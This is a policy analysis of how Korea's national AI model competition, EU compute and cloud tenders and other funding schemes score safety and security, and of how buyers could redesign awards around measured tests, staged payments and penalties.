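For the August round, the ministry raised the national benchmark to 15 points and added Korean language and instruction following. SK Telecom came first with 13.4, and the four teams averaged 13.05, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, a Korean news report on the detailed results. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined for the second round, came last with 12.7. That figure comes from 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column on whether Motif was right to contest its elimination.

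| Part of the August score | Points available | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Global index of AI ability | 25 | About 4 |
| National benchmark, including safety | 15 | 0.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 5.0 |

Users' opinions therefore had about seven times the effective weight of the national benchmark, and safety was only one of the benchmark's seven subjects.

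The totals were 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif, the only team to lose its place. Full marks on the whole national benchmark would have brought Motif to 68.1, still behind LG. Even a zero on safety probably wouldn't have eliminated LG, which finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, because safety was worth only about 2.1 points if the benchmark's seven subjects counted equally. A zero could have cost LG its place only if safety had carried more than a fifth of the benchmark's points.

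Teams had much more to gain from the global index, which combines tests of agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability, and has no safety category. Each index point was worth about a quarter of a point in the competition, so raising an index score by three points earned a team as much as the gap between the best and worst teams on the national benchmark. The teams' index scores ranged from 31 to 47, so the weaker teams had plenty of room to improve.

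All four teams scored at least 84% on the national benchmark. Their models may all have been fairly safe, or the safety questions may have been fairly easy. The published scores don't separate safety from the other subjects, and the benchmark changed between rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether any team's model became safer.

The Korean approach has one clear advantage over the EU gigafactory tender because it tests a working model, while the EU tender mostly scores descriptions. A team can't improve its result on the Korean test by hiring a better writer. But the test covers only the model's answers and not the developer's practice. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even though its developer lets every employee copy its weights.

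The safety evaluation also came late, in January, after the five teams had unveiled their models in December. A team could therefore have lost points for a bad result, but the result could not have kept its model from the public. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release. Korea had no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models for inspection.

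### The rule that removed Naver Cloud

The ministry wanted Korean companies to design and train the models themselves. A team could use open-source software, but it had to train its own weights from scratch. Naver Cloud had taken components for processing images and sound from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and left their weights unchanged.

Naver Cloud scored high enough to reach the second round, but the ministry disqualified it for failing the originality requirement, which was pass/fail. A pass/fail safety requirement could have the same effect, but the ministry made safety one of the scored criteria instead.

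The originality rule was also unusually easy to enforce. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister responsible, said that Naver Cloud's own technical report mentioned the borrowed components, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The expert panel could also check training logs, and anyone who has both models can compare their weights. Few safety practices leave such clear traces. For example, nobody can tell from a model whether its developer screened the staff who worked on it.

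Naver Cloud objected that it had its own component and that the borrowed ones played a minor part. The ministry did not consider this explanation, because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

Some experts thought the rule was wrong. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that national independence depends on the right to modify and run a model, not on whether its developer trained every part. If he is right, the rule pushed companies to spend processor time rebuilding components they could have used freely. A strict safety rule could waste money in the same way if officials chose the wrong requirement.

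### What the teams did next

Naver Cloud could have reapplied for the second round with a rebuilt model, but declined. NC AI, which had fallen short on the benchmarks, and Kakao, which had failed to win a place in 2025, also declined to reapply. The rule's most visible effect was therefore on which companies took part.

The remaining teams' reports don't show a change of method. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (January 2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) both describe SK Telecom's models as trained from scratch. The rule had been in the project's terms from the start, so SK Telecom may have chosen this method to qualify, or it may have preferred it anyway. The ministry reported no originality failure in August. This could be because the rule had led every team to comply, or only because the one team that had failed it was gone.

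Teams that wanted to comply had trouble finding out how. Ryu had promised more detailed criteria after the January dispute, but the teams started work on the second round without them. An official at one participating company told Digital Today that this made it hard to decide how to develop the model. A vague safety gate would cause the same problem.

There are better signs that teams responded to points. *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* (유, 2026) reports that in July 2026 teams were concentrating on practical uses for their models because they expected AI agents and industrial applications to count for more. At about the same time, AfterQuery, an American data company, reportedly offered to raise teams' scores on particular benchmarks. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* describes the controversy that followed.

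Motif had bought data related to the global index, but said it had done no special training to raise its score. The index's operator found no sign that any model had systematically memorised the tests. People in the industry pointed out that the operator sees only a model's answers, which can't fully reveal what its developer trained it on. If a safety test carried more points, data companies would presumably sell preparation for that too. Some of it might make models safer in general, but some would only improve their scores on the test.

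There is much less evidence that any team changed its safety practice. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes blind comparisons of Korean conversations in which its model's largest leads over a rival were on alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this partly to the model's better sense of which requests count as harmful in Korea. But Upstage is describing its own product, and a lead over a rival doesn't show that the company changed its safety practice.

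LG received credit for clearly considering safe and trustworthy AI, according to an automatic translation of Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). But Asia Business Daily (2026), describing the same assessment, mentions LG's work on agents and its partnerships with international organisations, and not safety. LG's expert score, which covered all the panel's criteria, was only 0.75 points above the average, so its work on safety can't have given it much of an advantage. LG had also published AI ethics principles in 2022, three years before the competition began, so the panel may well have rewarded something LG was already doing.

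Companies outside the competition also worked on safety. KT, a telecoms company that had failed to win a place in 2025, set out its testing methods in *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) and based them partly on Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. A Kakao model, which the government chose for its first safety evaluation, outscored older models from Meta and Mistral on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). So even if all the competing teams had become more careful, the new law would be at least as likely a cause as a couple of points in the competition's scoring.

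The third round, due early in 2027, will reduce three teams to two. Officials are still discussing the criteria with the teams, some of which want benchmarks to count for less. The safety test is part of the benchmarks, so that change would make it count for less too, unless the ministry moved it elsewhere.

The government has budgeted about 4.7 trillion won for a separate project to build a model closer to the world's best, but it has not decided how to choose the developers, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, an interview with Ryu and a colleague. The budget is more than a hundred times what each team gets in the current round, so bidders would find a safety condition on any award from it much harder to ignore.

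### What other competitions for processor time ask

Most other schemes require less than a test. In the UK's open call, reviewers assess responsible research but combine it with all the other criteria in a single star rating. Applicants can describe their precautions without anyone examining their earlier models.

The United States began its National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 to give researchers processors, data and software from public agencies and companies. Its first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the National Science Foundation announced the first 35 projects that May. The safety requirement therefore applied to the research topic. A group studying how to detect biased models could qualify even if it kept its own models on an unprotected server, while protein researchers had to wait for a later call, however careful they were. Choosing projects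 by topic is a sensible way to get more safety research, but it gives researchers in other fields no reason to work more safely.

Safety is not among the main criteria for awarding computing time at the EU's AI Factories, its smaller public AI centres. At the Czech centre IT4Innovations, reviewers use a category called "institutional readiness" to judge how fairly and openly an institution shares out its computing time among its own projects. The category does not cover security, but it shows that a computing centre can score how applicants run their organisations. A centre could score account management or the handling of sensitive data in the same way.

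India and Canada subsidise processor time. The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies. A separate part of the mission, Safe and Trusted AI, funds safety work on problems such as deepfakes and bias. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, pays up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian computing services for small and medium-sized companies, but only half the cost of foreign ones.

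In Canada, a company with a C$3 million bill can receive C$500,000 more if it chooses a Canadian provider instead of a foreign one. Neither country raises its subsidy rate for companies that protect their weights better or test their models more thoroughly, so companies gain no extra subsidy by doing more than the scheme's basic terms require.

| Scheme | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|
| Korea's model competition | Scored, as one subject in a national benchmark |
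| UK open call | Scored, as part of a single overall rating |
| US pilot, first call | Gate on the subject of the research |
| EU AI Factories | Absent from the main criteria |
| IndiaAI | Separate programme; absent from the subsidy rate |
| Canada's fund | Absent from the subsidy rate |

### Ethics review before the money arrives

Research funders have experimented with stronger conditions. In 2020 Stanford University began to require an "ethics and society review" for some of its AI grants. Applicants had to describe the risks their research posed to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields read each statement and could ask for changes. Stanford released the money only after the researchers had completed the review.

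Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated the first year. About 26 researchers answered their survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design, though with so few responses the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes, which suggests that researchers found it tolerable. But "influenced the design" could describe anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. The researchers also knew that the university hoped for a positive answer, and the survey had no comparison group of applicants who had not faced a review. Observing a change would require comparing each project's original plan with the team's work a year later, and doing the same for similar projects elsewhere.

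Even so, the Stanford applicants had less reason to hide a risk than bidders in a scored competition, because they were not competing on their ethics statements. Admitting that a model could help criminals led to a discussion of what to do. In a scored competition, a researcher who admits this may lose points to a rival who keeps quiet.

### Gender equality as a condition of research funding

British medical schools faced a stricter condition, and researchers have measured some of the results. In 2011 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, announced that they would need a silver award from Athena SWAN, a gender-equality scheme for universities, to be shortlisted for certain large health research grants. To win the award, a department had to study its own staff data, write an action plan and show some progress. The next competition for these grants, in 2016, distributed £816 million.

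The condition quickly changed what medical schools applied for, and many more of them sought awards. Its effect on women's careers is harder to establish. The economist Ian Gregory-Smith (2018), in *Positive Action Towards Gender Equality*, found that women's position in medical schools had improved, but found no evidence that it had improved more in schools with silver awards than in others.

Pavel Ovseiko and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Effect of Athena SWAN Funding Incentives on Women's Research Leadership* (2020). At the research centres that received the grants, women held more of the mid-level leadership posts and controlled more of the money after the condition took effect. The study measured a change in who led research rather than relying on a survey of opinions. But women were advancing in medicine generally over those years, and every centre had to meet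 the condition, so there was no similar group of centres without it for comparison.

Both findings can be true. Universities that wanted the grants may have appointed more women to lead parts of their bids, which would appear in the centres' figures without much changing the careers of other women in the same schools.

Louise Caffrey and colleagues (2016) studied how medical departments carried out the scheme and found that women did a disproportionate share of the work it required. The time they spent on applications left them less time for the research that leads to promotion. In 2020 the funder dropped the condition as part of a government effort to reduce bureaucracy in research.

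### A statement in every paper

NeurIPS, one of the most important machine-learning conferences, tried a much lighter condition in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, including possible harms. Publishing there can help a researcher get a job or a grant, so authors had a strong reason to comply. But the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of what its statement contained, which meant that the statement's quality had almost no effect on whether a paper was accepted.

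In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the broader impact statements from all papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. They found that authors differed in how much they engaged with broader impacts and in how willing they were to discuss harms alongside benefits. They concluded that such requirements need better incentives and clearer guidance. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

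These statements are good evidence of what researchers were willing to write, but they can't show whether anyone chose a different project or withheld a dangerous tool, because authors wrote them after finishing the research. Stanford's review came before the work began, when a researcher could still change the plan easily.

### Promises without a prize

AI companies have also made safety promises with no public award at stake. Sixteen companies signed up to voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023, such as testing models, reporting their limits and protecting their weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on its public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

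The companies earned just over half of the available marks on average, and OpenAI came first with 83%. They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This is the kind of information security that a public compute award would be most likely to require.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies made public, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. A zero in this audit therefore does not prove that a company's security was poor. A public buyer, unlike academics working from company websites, could send in an inspector under a confidentiality agreement.

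The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. None got better than a C+. Only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The institute has strong views about how companies should behave, and other graders might be more generous, but whether a company reported such tests depends much less on opinion.

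These audits also show that some developers adopt safety measures without a prize. Naver published a framework for managing severe AI risks in June 2024, more than a year before the Korean competition began. The competition gave no separate points for having such a framework, and it later eliminated Naver's cloud subsidiary for using borrowed image and sound components.

### Developers with their own processors

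The developers whose safety practice matters most are the least likely to need a public award. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement for access to up to one million of Google's AI chips. Running all of them at once for eight hours would supply 8 million chip hours, the total in the UK's open call. The chips differ in power, but no plausible adjustment for that would make the UK call attractive to a company of that size, especially if it required an audit.

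Even in Korea, some teams depend on the award much more than others. The latest support is worth roughly 0.2% of SK Telecom's annual revenue, while 1,000 advanced chips may determine whether a start-up such as Upstage can train its next large model. If a safety condition cost each company 10 billion won to meet, both would still gain a net 30 billion won from the award, but SK Telecom could turn it down much more easily.

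Two of the companies that declined to reapply, Naver Cloud and Kakao, had another source of chips. They are among the three operators of Korea's publicly funded GPUs, and the three could keep up to 3,000 of those GPUs for themselves. An equal split would give each operator about 1,000, close to what a surviving team gets in the model competition, and neither Naver Cloud nor Kakao needed to rebuild its model to get them.

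A buyer could close this gap by attaching the same safety conditions to all the processors it pays for, including those an operator keeps. It can't attach them to processors a company buys itself, which remain subject only to the law, private contracts and the company's own policies.

Winning teams receive processors and may also call themselves national AI companies, a title that could help them attract customers and investors. After its elimination, Motif said it would continue to develop models without the government's support, but it still fought for the release of the detailed scores. Reputation may therefore give a small award some influence over a large company. But the company can protect its reputation by doing well on whatever decides the ranking, which in Korea has mostly been usefulness and general ability.

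## Which scoring designs would reward real safety practice?

A public buyer is most likely to change how bidders work if it requires basic controls for entry, awards points for results measured by its own testers, and withholds part of the payment until later tests confirm those results. Buyers in other markets have tried each of these measures separately. A computing tender would need to combine them, because entry requirements give companies no reason to exceed them, and a test before the award can't show whether the results will hold the following year.

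### Eight designs compared

| Design | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate for basic controls | Strengths elsewhere hide a basic weakness | May deter small firms; no reward for doing more | Korea's originality rule, which removed a leading developer |
| Separate security score with its own minimum | Good user support earns "security" marks | One more assessment to run | The EU's cloud tender, described below |
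| Points for test results | Good writing beats good practice | Testing every serious bid | Acea's contractors |
| Published numeric bands | Bidders can't tell what an improvement earns | Bands go out of date | Highway contracts scored in days |
| Specialist evaluators | Evaluators believe plans that would not work | Specialists are scarce | Mostly buyers' own complaints |
| Payment or processor time in stages | Practice slips after the award | Winners must borrow more | Stanford's ethics review, from a small survey |
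| Repayment or exclusion for false claims | Lying pays | Investigations and lawsuits | Settlements with US defence suppliers |
| Past conduct in renewals | Winners have nothing more to gain | Newcomers have no record | Acea and the Dutch employment agency |

A pass-or-fail gate suits basic controls, such as two-factor authentication for every administrator, but bidders need enough time to meet it. The US Defense Department planned to require outside certification before there were enough assessors. A buyer can avoid this problem by publishing the requirement long before the deadline, or by giving bidders with small gaps a fixed period to close them.

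Scoring security separately keeps it from being lost in a broader criterion. But when the minimum score is high, as in the EU gigafactory tender, every qualifying bidder already has much of the available score, so fewer points are left to distinguish between them. A buyer with a good pass/fail requirement for security can start every bidder that passes at zero, so that they compete for all the points.

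Scoring bids on test results has the strongest evidence behind it. The scores companies give themselves are a poor substitute, as US defence suppliers' scores showed. Testing bids costs more than reading them, but not much compared with the award. If each test cost €300,000, testing 15 bids would cost €4.5 million, about 0.5% of the roughly €1 billion the EU has committed to gigafactories.

The gigafactory tender already converts numbers into marks in several ways. It scores energy overhead in bands and the number of chips on a straight line. For AI benchmarks, EuroHPC JU gives the best bid full marks and the others a proportional share. If security were scored this way, the best bid would get full marks even if every bid were insecure. Bands are easy to check, but a bidder in the middle of a band has little reason to improve. A straight line avoids this problem if the measurement is precise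 enough.

Specialist evaluators can recognise a plan that would fail, but there is little evidence that using them changes what bidders do. They are probably most useful for designing the tests, since anyone can score the results. For example, once a tester has recorded that an operator took nine hours to restore a system, a non-specialist can look up the marks for that time.

A buyer that pays in stages can withhold later payments without going to court. Processor time is especially easy to stage, because a research group can start with a quarter of its hours and doesn't need a loan while it waits for the rest.

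Penalties for false claims work only if bidders make precise claims, such as a promise to close unused accounts within a day. Insiders exposed all five American cases described earlier, so a buyer that relies on such penalties should also protect and reward people who report false claims.

Counting past conduct in renewals should work better for research groups that apply every year than for a one-off gigafactory.

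### The Commission's two scores for cloud providers

The European Commission has used a gate and a weighted score together. In October 2025 it launched a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, worth €180 million according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). It wanted to know how free each provider was of foreign control.

European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) rates providers on eight objectives, each from level 0 (exclusive foreign control) to level 4 (complete EU control). The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that falls short on one of them. It then calculates a score out of 100 for the remaining bids, which counts towards their quality marks:

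| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategy and ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

A provider with no marks for supply chain and full marks on everything else could score 80 points, but the minimum level would eliminate it. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* confirms that the minimum takes precedence over the score, and that a provider's overall level is its lowest on any objective. This rule suits security because attackers look for the weakest point.

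The framework is less useful as a measure of security. The security and compliance objective makes up only 10% of the score, which the Commission justifies by pointing to safeguards elsewhere in the procedure. This objective covers certificates, legal compliance and whether security staff work under EU jurisdiction, so a provider could improve its score without becoming harder to attack. Energy efficiency also counts towards "sovereignty", which makes the total score harder to interpret.

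The European Commission chose four winners in April 2026. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that STACKIT, Scaleway, and a group led by Post Telecom reached level 3. The fourth winner, a group led by Proximus, reached level 2, the minimum. That group uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between Thales and Google Cloud.

A minimum one level higher would have excluded the Proximus group. EuroStack (2025), which campaigns for European technology, pointed out before the award that the buyer's choice of minimum would decide whether such providers could take part. It wanted control by European entities to be a fixed condition. The same problem would arise with security, since a buyer under pressure to attract bids can lower the minimum until every bidder meets it.

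The result doesn't show that any provider changed its practice. The award came six months after the launch, which is enough time to gather documents but not to rebuild a cloud service, and Thales and Google had set up S3NS years earlier. The framework could have more effect on later tenders because the Commission has since published the scoring method with a calculator, so a provider can work out which change would raise its level.

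The Commission also found two faults that a security score should avoid. Level 4 has little practical use because no bidder can reach it while Europe depends on foreign chips, so it gives bidders no reason to improve. Checking bidders' self-declarations also took a lot of work. The questionnaire had 43 questions, and 19 of them applied to every technical layer of the service. For a service with ten layers, each bidder would have to give 190 answers to those 19 questions alone.

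The Commission may use the results after the award to decide which systems each provider can run, so a better rating could bring a provider more sensitive work. This approach is worth copying for gigafactories. If their contracts left part of each year's purchases open, public buyers could buy more computing time from the centres with the best test results, which would give operators a reason to keep competing after the award.

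### Korea's criteria for buying AI

South Korea is preparing criteria for AI products that public bodies buy, but they don't apply to awards of processors. *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes planned criteria on whether the model suits its purpose, how robust and transparent it is, and how the supplier manages risks over the product's life. The Public Procurement Service, the government's central buyer, is adapting them to its different purchasing schemes.

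The criteria are still under development and will be non-binding, so there is no evidence yet on whether suppliers respond to them. According to the agency, buyers had little capacity to evaluate AI and lacked clear criteria for telling real AI products from ordinary software with an AI label. An award criterion on "robustness" would be of little use to an official who can't tell whether a product contains AI.

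Korea has a strong purchasing scheme to which it could add good tests. Its Public Procurement Service designates some goods and software from smaller companies as "excellent products", which public bodies can buy directly for up to six years. In one round it chose 50 of 315 applicants, and sales under the scheme in the previous year were 4.6 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Public Procurement Service Newly Designates 50 Excellent Procurement Products*.

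The Public Procurement Service's *우수조달물품 지정ㆍ관리 규정* (2026), which sets out the scheme's rules, combines several of the designs in the table. Five to ten experts mark each product, and the agency drops the highest and lowest marks, which limits the influence of an evaluator with a favourite. A product normally needs 70 points to pass. Officials then check the production site, although documents can sometimes replace the visit. A designation lasts three years and can be extended by up to three more. During that time the agency may test the product, survey its users twice a year and revoke the designation if the application contained false documents.

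A supplier could therefore lose years of sales if its product fails a later test. The rules also let an applicant that reapplies within a year keep its best earlier mark. That makes sense for a product that hasn't changed, but a security score shouldn't copy it because a company's security can get worse in a few months.

Korea has also made entry easier for AI companies. Herald Business reports that the agency exempted them from requirements on past deliveries and set up dedicated AI evaluation panels, and that AI designations rose by 90% in a year. The exemption helps new companies, but past deliveries are one of the few pieces of evidence a supplier can't write for itself, so the new panels need good tests to replace them.

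### Rewriting the gigafactory item

EuroHPC JU could combine these designs by rewriting the 15-mark item in the gigafactory tender for a later competition. It could move user support and other service quality to the score for scale and services, which already covers the range and quality of services. Certification would become a pass/fail requirement. A bidder would need a full ISO 27001 certificate covering an existing data centre, whereas the present rules also accept one "in progress". The new centre would need its own certificate before payments began.

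Measured security would then get 10 of the 100 final points. The old item frees 3 of them. The other 7 would come from the remaining quality criteria, which would shrink from 47 points to 40, so each would lose about 15% of its weight. The financial plan would fall from 8 points to 6.8, for example, and EU added value from 6 to 5.1. With every component scored from 0 to 100, the formula becomes:

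Final score = 0.4 × other quality + 0.1 × measured security + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

The cheapest bid gets 25 points for price, and a bid that costs 67% more gets 15. Full marks for security could make up that 10-point difference. Each point corresponds to 4% of the computing time that the cheapest bidder would supply for the same money, or about €16 million for a large centre with €400 million of public purchases.

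The new centre doesn't exist when bidders apply, so testers would have to examine another one. EuroHPC JU already makes this easier by requiring every bidder to list at least one data centre that it has operated in the last three years. If a bidder relies on another company's experience, that company must do the corresponding work itself. Testers could pick a centre from the list at random, which would stop bidders from preparing just one for inspection.

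| What testers measure | Points | Half the points | All the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast staff notice a simulated attack | 3 | Within 24 hours | Within 1 hour |
| Whether one customer can reach another's data | 3 | One weakness, fixed within a week | No weakness found |
| How fast 95% of machines get urgent fixes | 2 | 7 days | 3 days |
| How fast departing staff lose access | 1 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
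| How fast a system chosen by testers recovers | 1 | 12 hours | 4 hours |

The thresholds are only examples. EuroHPC JU would need to measure some ordinary centres first and set the bands so that a typical one scored near the middle. It should also publish the bands about a year before the deadline. Eighteen weeks may be enough for a bidder to start closing accounts faster, but probably not to redesign how its network separates customers.

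Each band needs evidence that the bidder didn't write. Testers would launch the simulated attack without warning and compare their own log with when the security team raised the alarm. To check separation between customers, they would rent two accounts and try to get from one into the other. They would check update records against scans of randomly chosen machines, and use payroll records to find when staff left and access logs to see whether their accounts were used afterwards. To test recovery, they would choose a system and time how long the bidder took to restore it.

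EuroHPC JU would choose and pay the testers, as the regulator did in the Gujarat experiment, and assign them at random. They would test bids between the deadline and the award. They could skip any bid that was more than ten points behind the lowest winning bid before security marks were added, because it could not catch up. Testing of bids on the reserve list could wait until more money became available.

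The following example compares a careful bid with a cheap one, assuming that they are equal on everything else:

| | Careful bid | Cheap bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20% above the lowest | Lowest |
| Points for price | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Points for security, current item | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Total, current item | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| Points for security, redesign | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Total, redesign | 28.8 | 28.0 |

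If the careful bidder wins only because the weights changed, that is a selection effect. But the cheap bidder could still win by earning one more security point or by cutting its price by slightly more than 4% (about €16 million). If installing fixes faster would earn that point for less than that, the cheap bidder has a good reason to do so before it bids.

The winner's test results would become contract standards for the new centre. A different team would repeat the tests during the technical audit before the first payment, then once a year on a random date, and again before any Phase 2 contract. For each point by which the centre fell short, the buyers would deduct about €3.2 million from that year's payments (the €16 million per point, spread over five years). If an annual test had only a 50% chance of catching a shortfall, the deduction would have to double. The contract should describe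 the deduction as a price adjustment, since the operator would lose roughly what the unearned point had allowed it to charge.

Ten points for security may be more than the public wants to pay for. They could offset a price 67% above the lowest, and at that price the same money buys 40% less computing time. A maximum of five points could offset a price gap of 25%. In practice, the effect would usually be smaller than the maximum. For example, if all serious bidders scored between 5 and 8 out of 10, security could make up for a price difference of about 14%.

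### Tests for model developers

Competitions for processor time need to test the developer and its model rather than a data centre. The most direct test is an outside evaluation. A government institute could evaluate the model before release, whereas Korea's safety evaluation came too late to delay a release. Part of the award could then depend on the result. A team awarded 1.4 million GPU hours, the largest request the UK's open call allowed, might get 350,000 at the start and the rest after the test.

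The test should have its own published score and minimum, so that a team can't make up for poor safety with good mathematics. It should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Otherwise a model that refused every chemistry question would get full marks, even though it would be useless to chemists.

Incident records need more careful scoring, because developers will report fewer incidents if they lose points for each one. Suppose one developer reports six incidents, each within two days, and another reports none, though it knew about a leak for a month before a journalist uncovered it. The first should score higher. A buyer could give points for fast reporting and repair, and deduct points for incidents that a developer knew about and hid.

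Testers could check how well a developer protects its weights by placing a large decoy file on its network and trying to copy it out. The result would show how far an intruder could get and whether anyone noticed. This is a much better test than asking for a security policy, and it doesn't put the real model at risk.

Small projects don't need all of this. A group that wants 50,000 GPU hours to study proteins could just meet a pass/fail requirement on passwords and access. The buyer should base the level of testing on both the size of the request and what the model could do, because a large climate simulation may be harmless while a much smaller project adapts an existing model for hacking.

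### What EU law allows

The gigafactory tender follows the EU's Financial Regulation, which covers purchases from the EU budget. National and local buyers follow the 2014 directive. Both sets of rules require buyers to treat bidders equally and to keep their demands proportionate to the contract.

Scoring a bidder's results from another site is risky because the criteria must be linked to the contract. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Greek town could not rank bidders on their past experience, because experience concerns whether a company is fit to do the job. In 2015 it allowed a buyer to score the experience of the particular team that would carry out a contract. The redesign is closer to the second case, because the same company would run the new centre and its test results would become binding standards there. The buyer would therefore be scoring what it would get. A losing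 bidder might still challenge this in court.

By the same reasoning, a buyer can probably score how a model developer will test and protect the model it trains on public processors, but would have more trouble justifying points for the safety of the developer's other models.

Proportionality favours matching the tests to the size of the award. A simulated attack is reasonable before a €400 million purchase, but excessive for a start-up that wants a few weeks on a supercomputer. Equal treatment means every bidder should face the same tests with the same notice, and the tender documents should explain which bids the buyer will test. Numerical results help here, because a buyer can defend a measured nine hours more easily than an opinion that one plan was "more mature" than another.

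The procurement law that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 would give national buyers full discretion over which quality criteria to use and how to weight them, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* adds that the draft accepts criteria linked indirectly as well as directly to the contract, which would make it easier to score a bidder's supply chain.

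Buyers could still set minimum requirements instead of awarding points. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* notes that they could depart from the rule on scoring quality if specifications or contract terms already ensured quality. That exception would be sensible for basic controls, but a buyer could also use it to avoid scoring security at all. The current rules will apply for some time, as ANCE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing negotiations. The new law would replace the directives but not the Financial Regulation.

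### Newcomers, gaming and crowded criteria

New companies have no record, so points for past conduct can protect established firms. Tests are fairer to newcomers, since a new company can close old accounts as fast as an established one. The disadvantage to newcomers is limited for gigafactories, because every bidder needs data-centre experience anyway. In competitions for processor time, the buyer could offer free tests before the deadline and count past conduct only in renewals, when every applicant has had a chance to build a record. A test on one day is still weaker evidence than years of good conduct, so a newcomer's first award should be smaller or come in more stages.

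Companies will also prepare for the tests, as Korean teams reportedly could by buying data aimed at particular benchmarks. This does less harm when the preparation itself improves safety, as when a company closes accounts faster to earn points, than when a developer trains its model on the likely questions and may improve nothing else. Buyers can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by drawing each test at random from a longer list and changing the questions for models each round. Staff may still neglect unmeasured tasks, so testers should also report serious weaknesses outside the list and have the power to delay a payment until the operator fixes them.

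The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to solve. Korea's procurement agency named it as an obstacle, and the Commission struggled with the workload of checking declarations. Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean agency announced a professional evaluation system for large software projects. Governments could share one testing team, since few of them hold these competitions often enough to keep one busy. They could also share test results. Jones Day describes a "once-only" principle in the proposed EU law, meant to reduce bidders' paperwork. If governments extended it to security tests, one good result could help a company in several tenders, giving it more reason to improve its security.

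A final objection is that public awards already pursue too many aims. The gigafactory tender covers price, scale, finance, energy, sovereignty and European industry, and if every aim got ten points for its own tests, none would have much influence. The German research on longer lists of criteria partly supports this worry. But the redesign shortens the list by replacing the twelve elements in the present item with five measurements. For other aims too, a buyer could give points only for things that the winner controls and a tester can measure. The guardrails that gigafactory bidders offer to public users would then earn points only if they withstood an attack.
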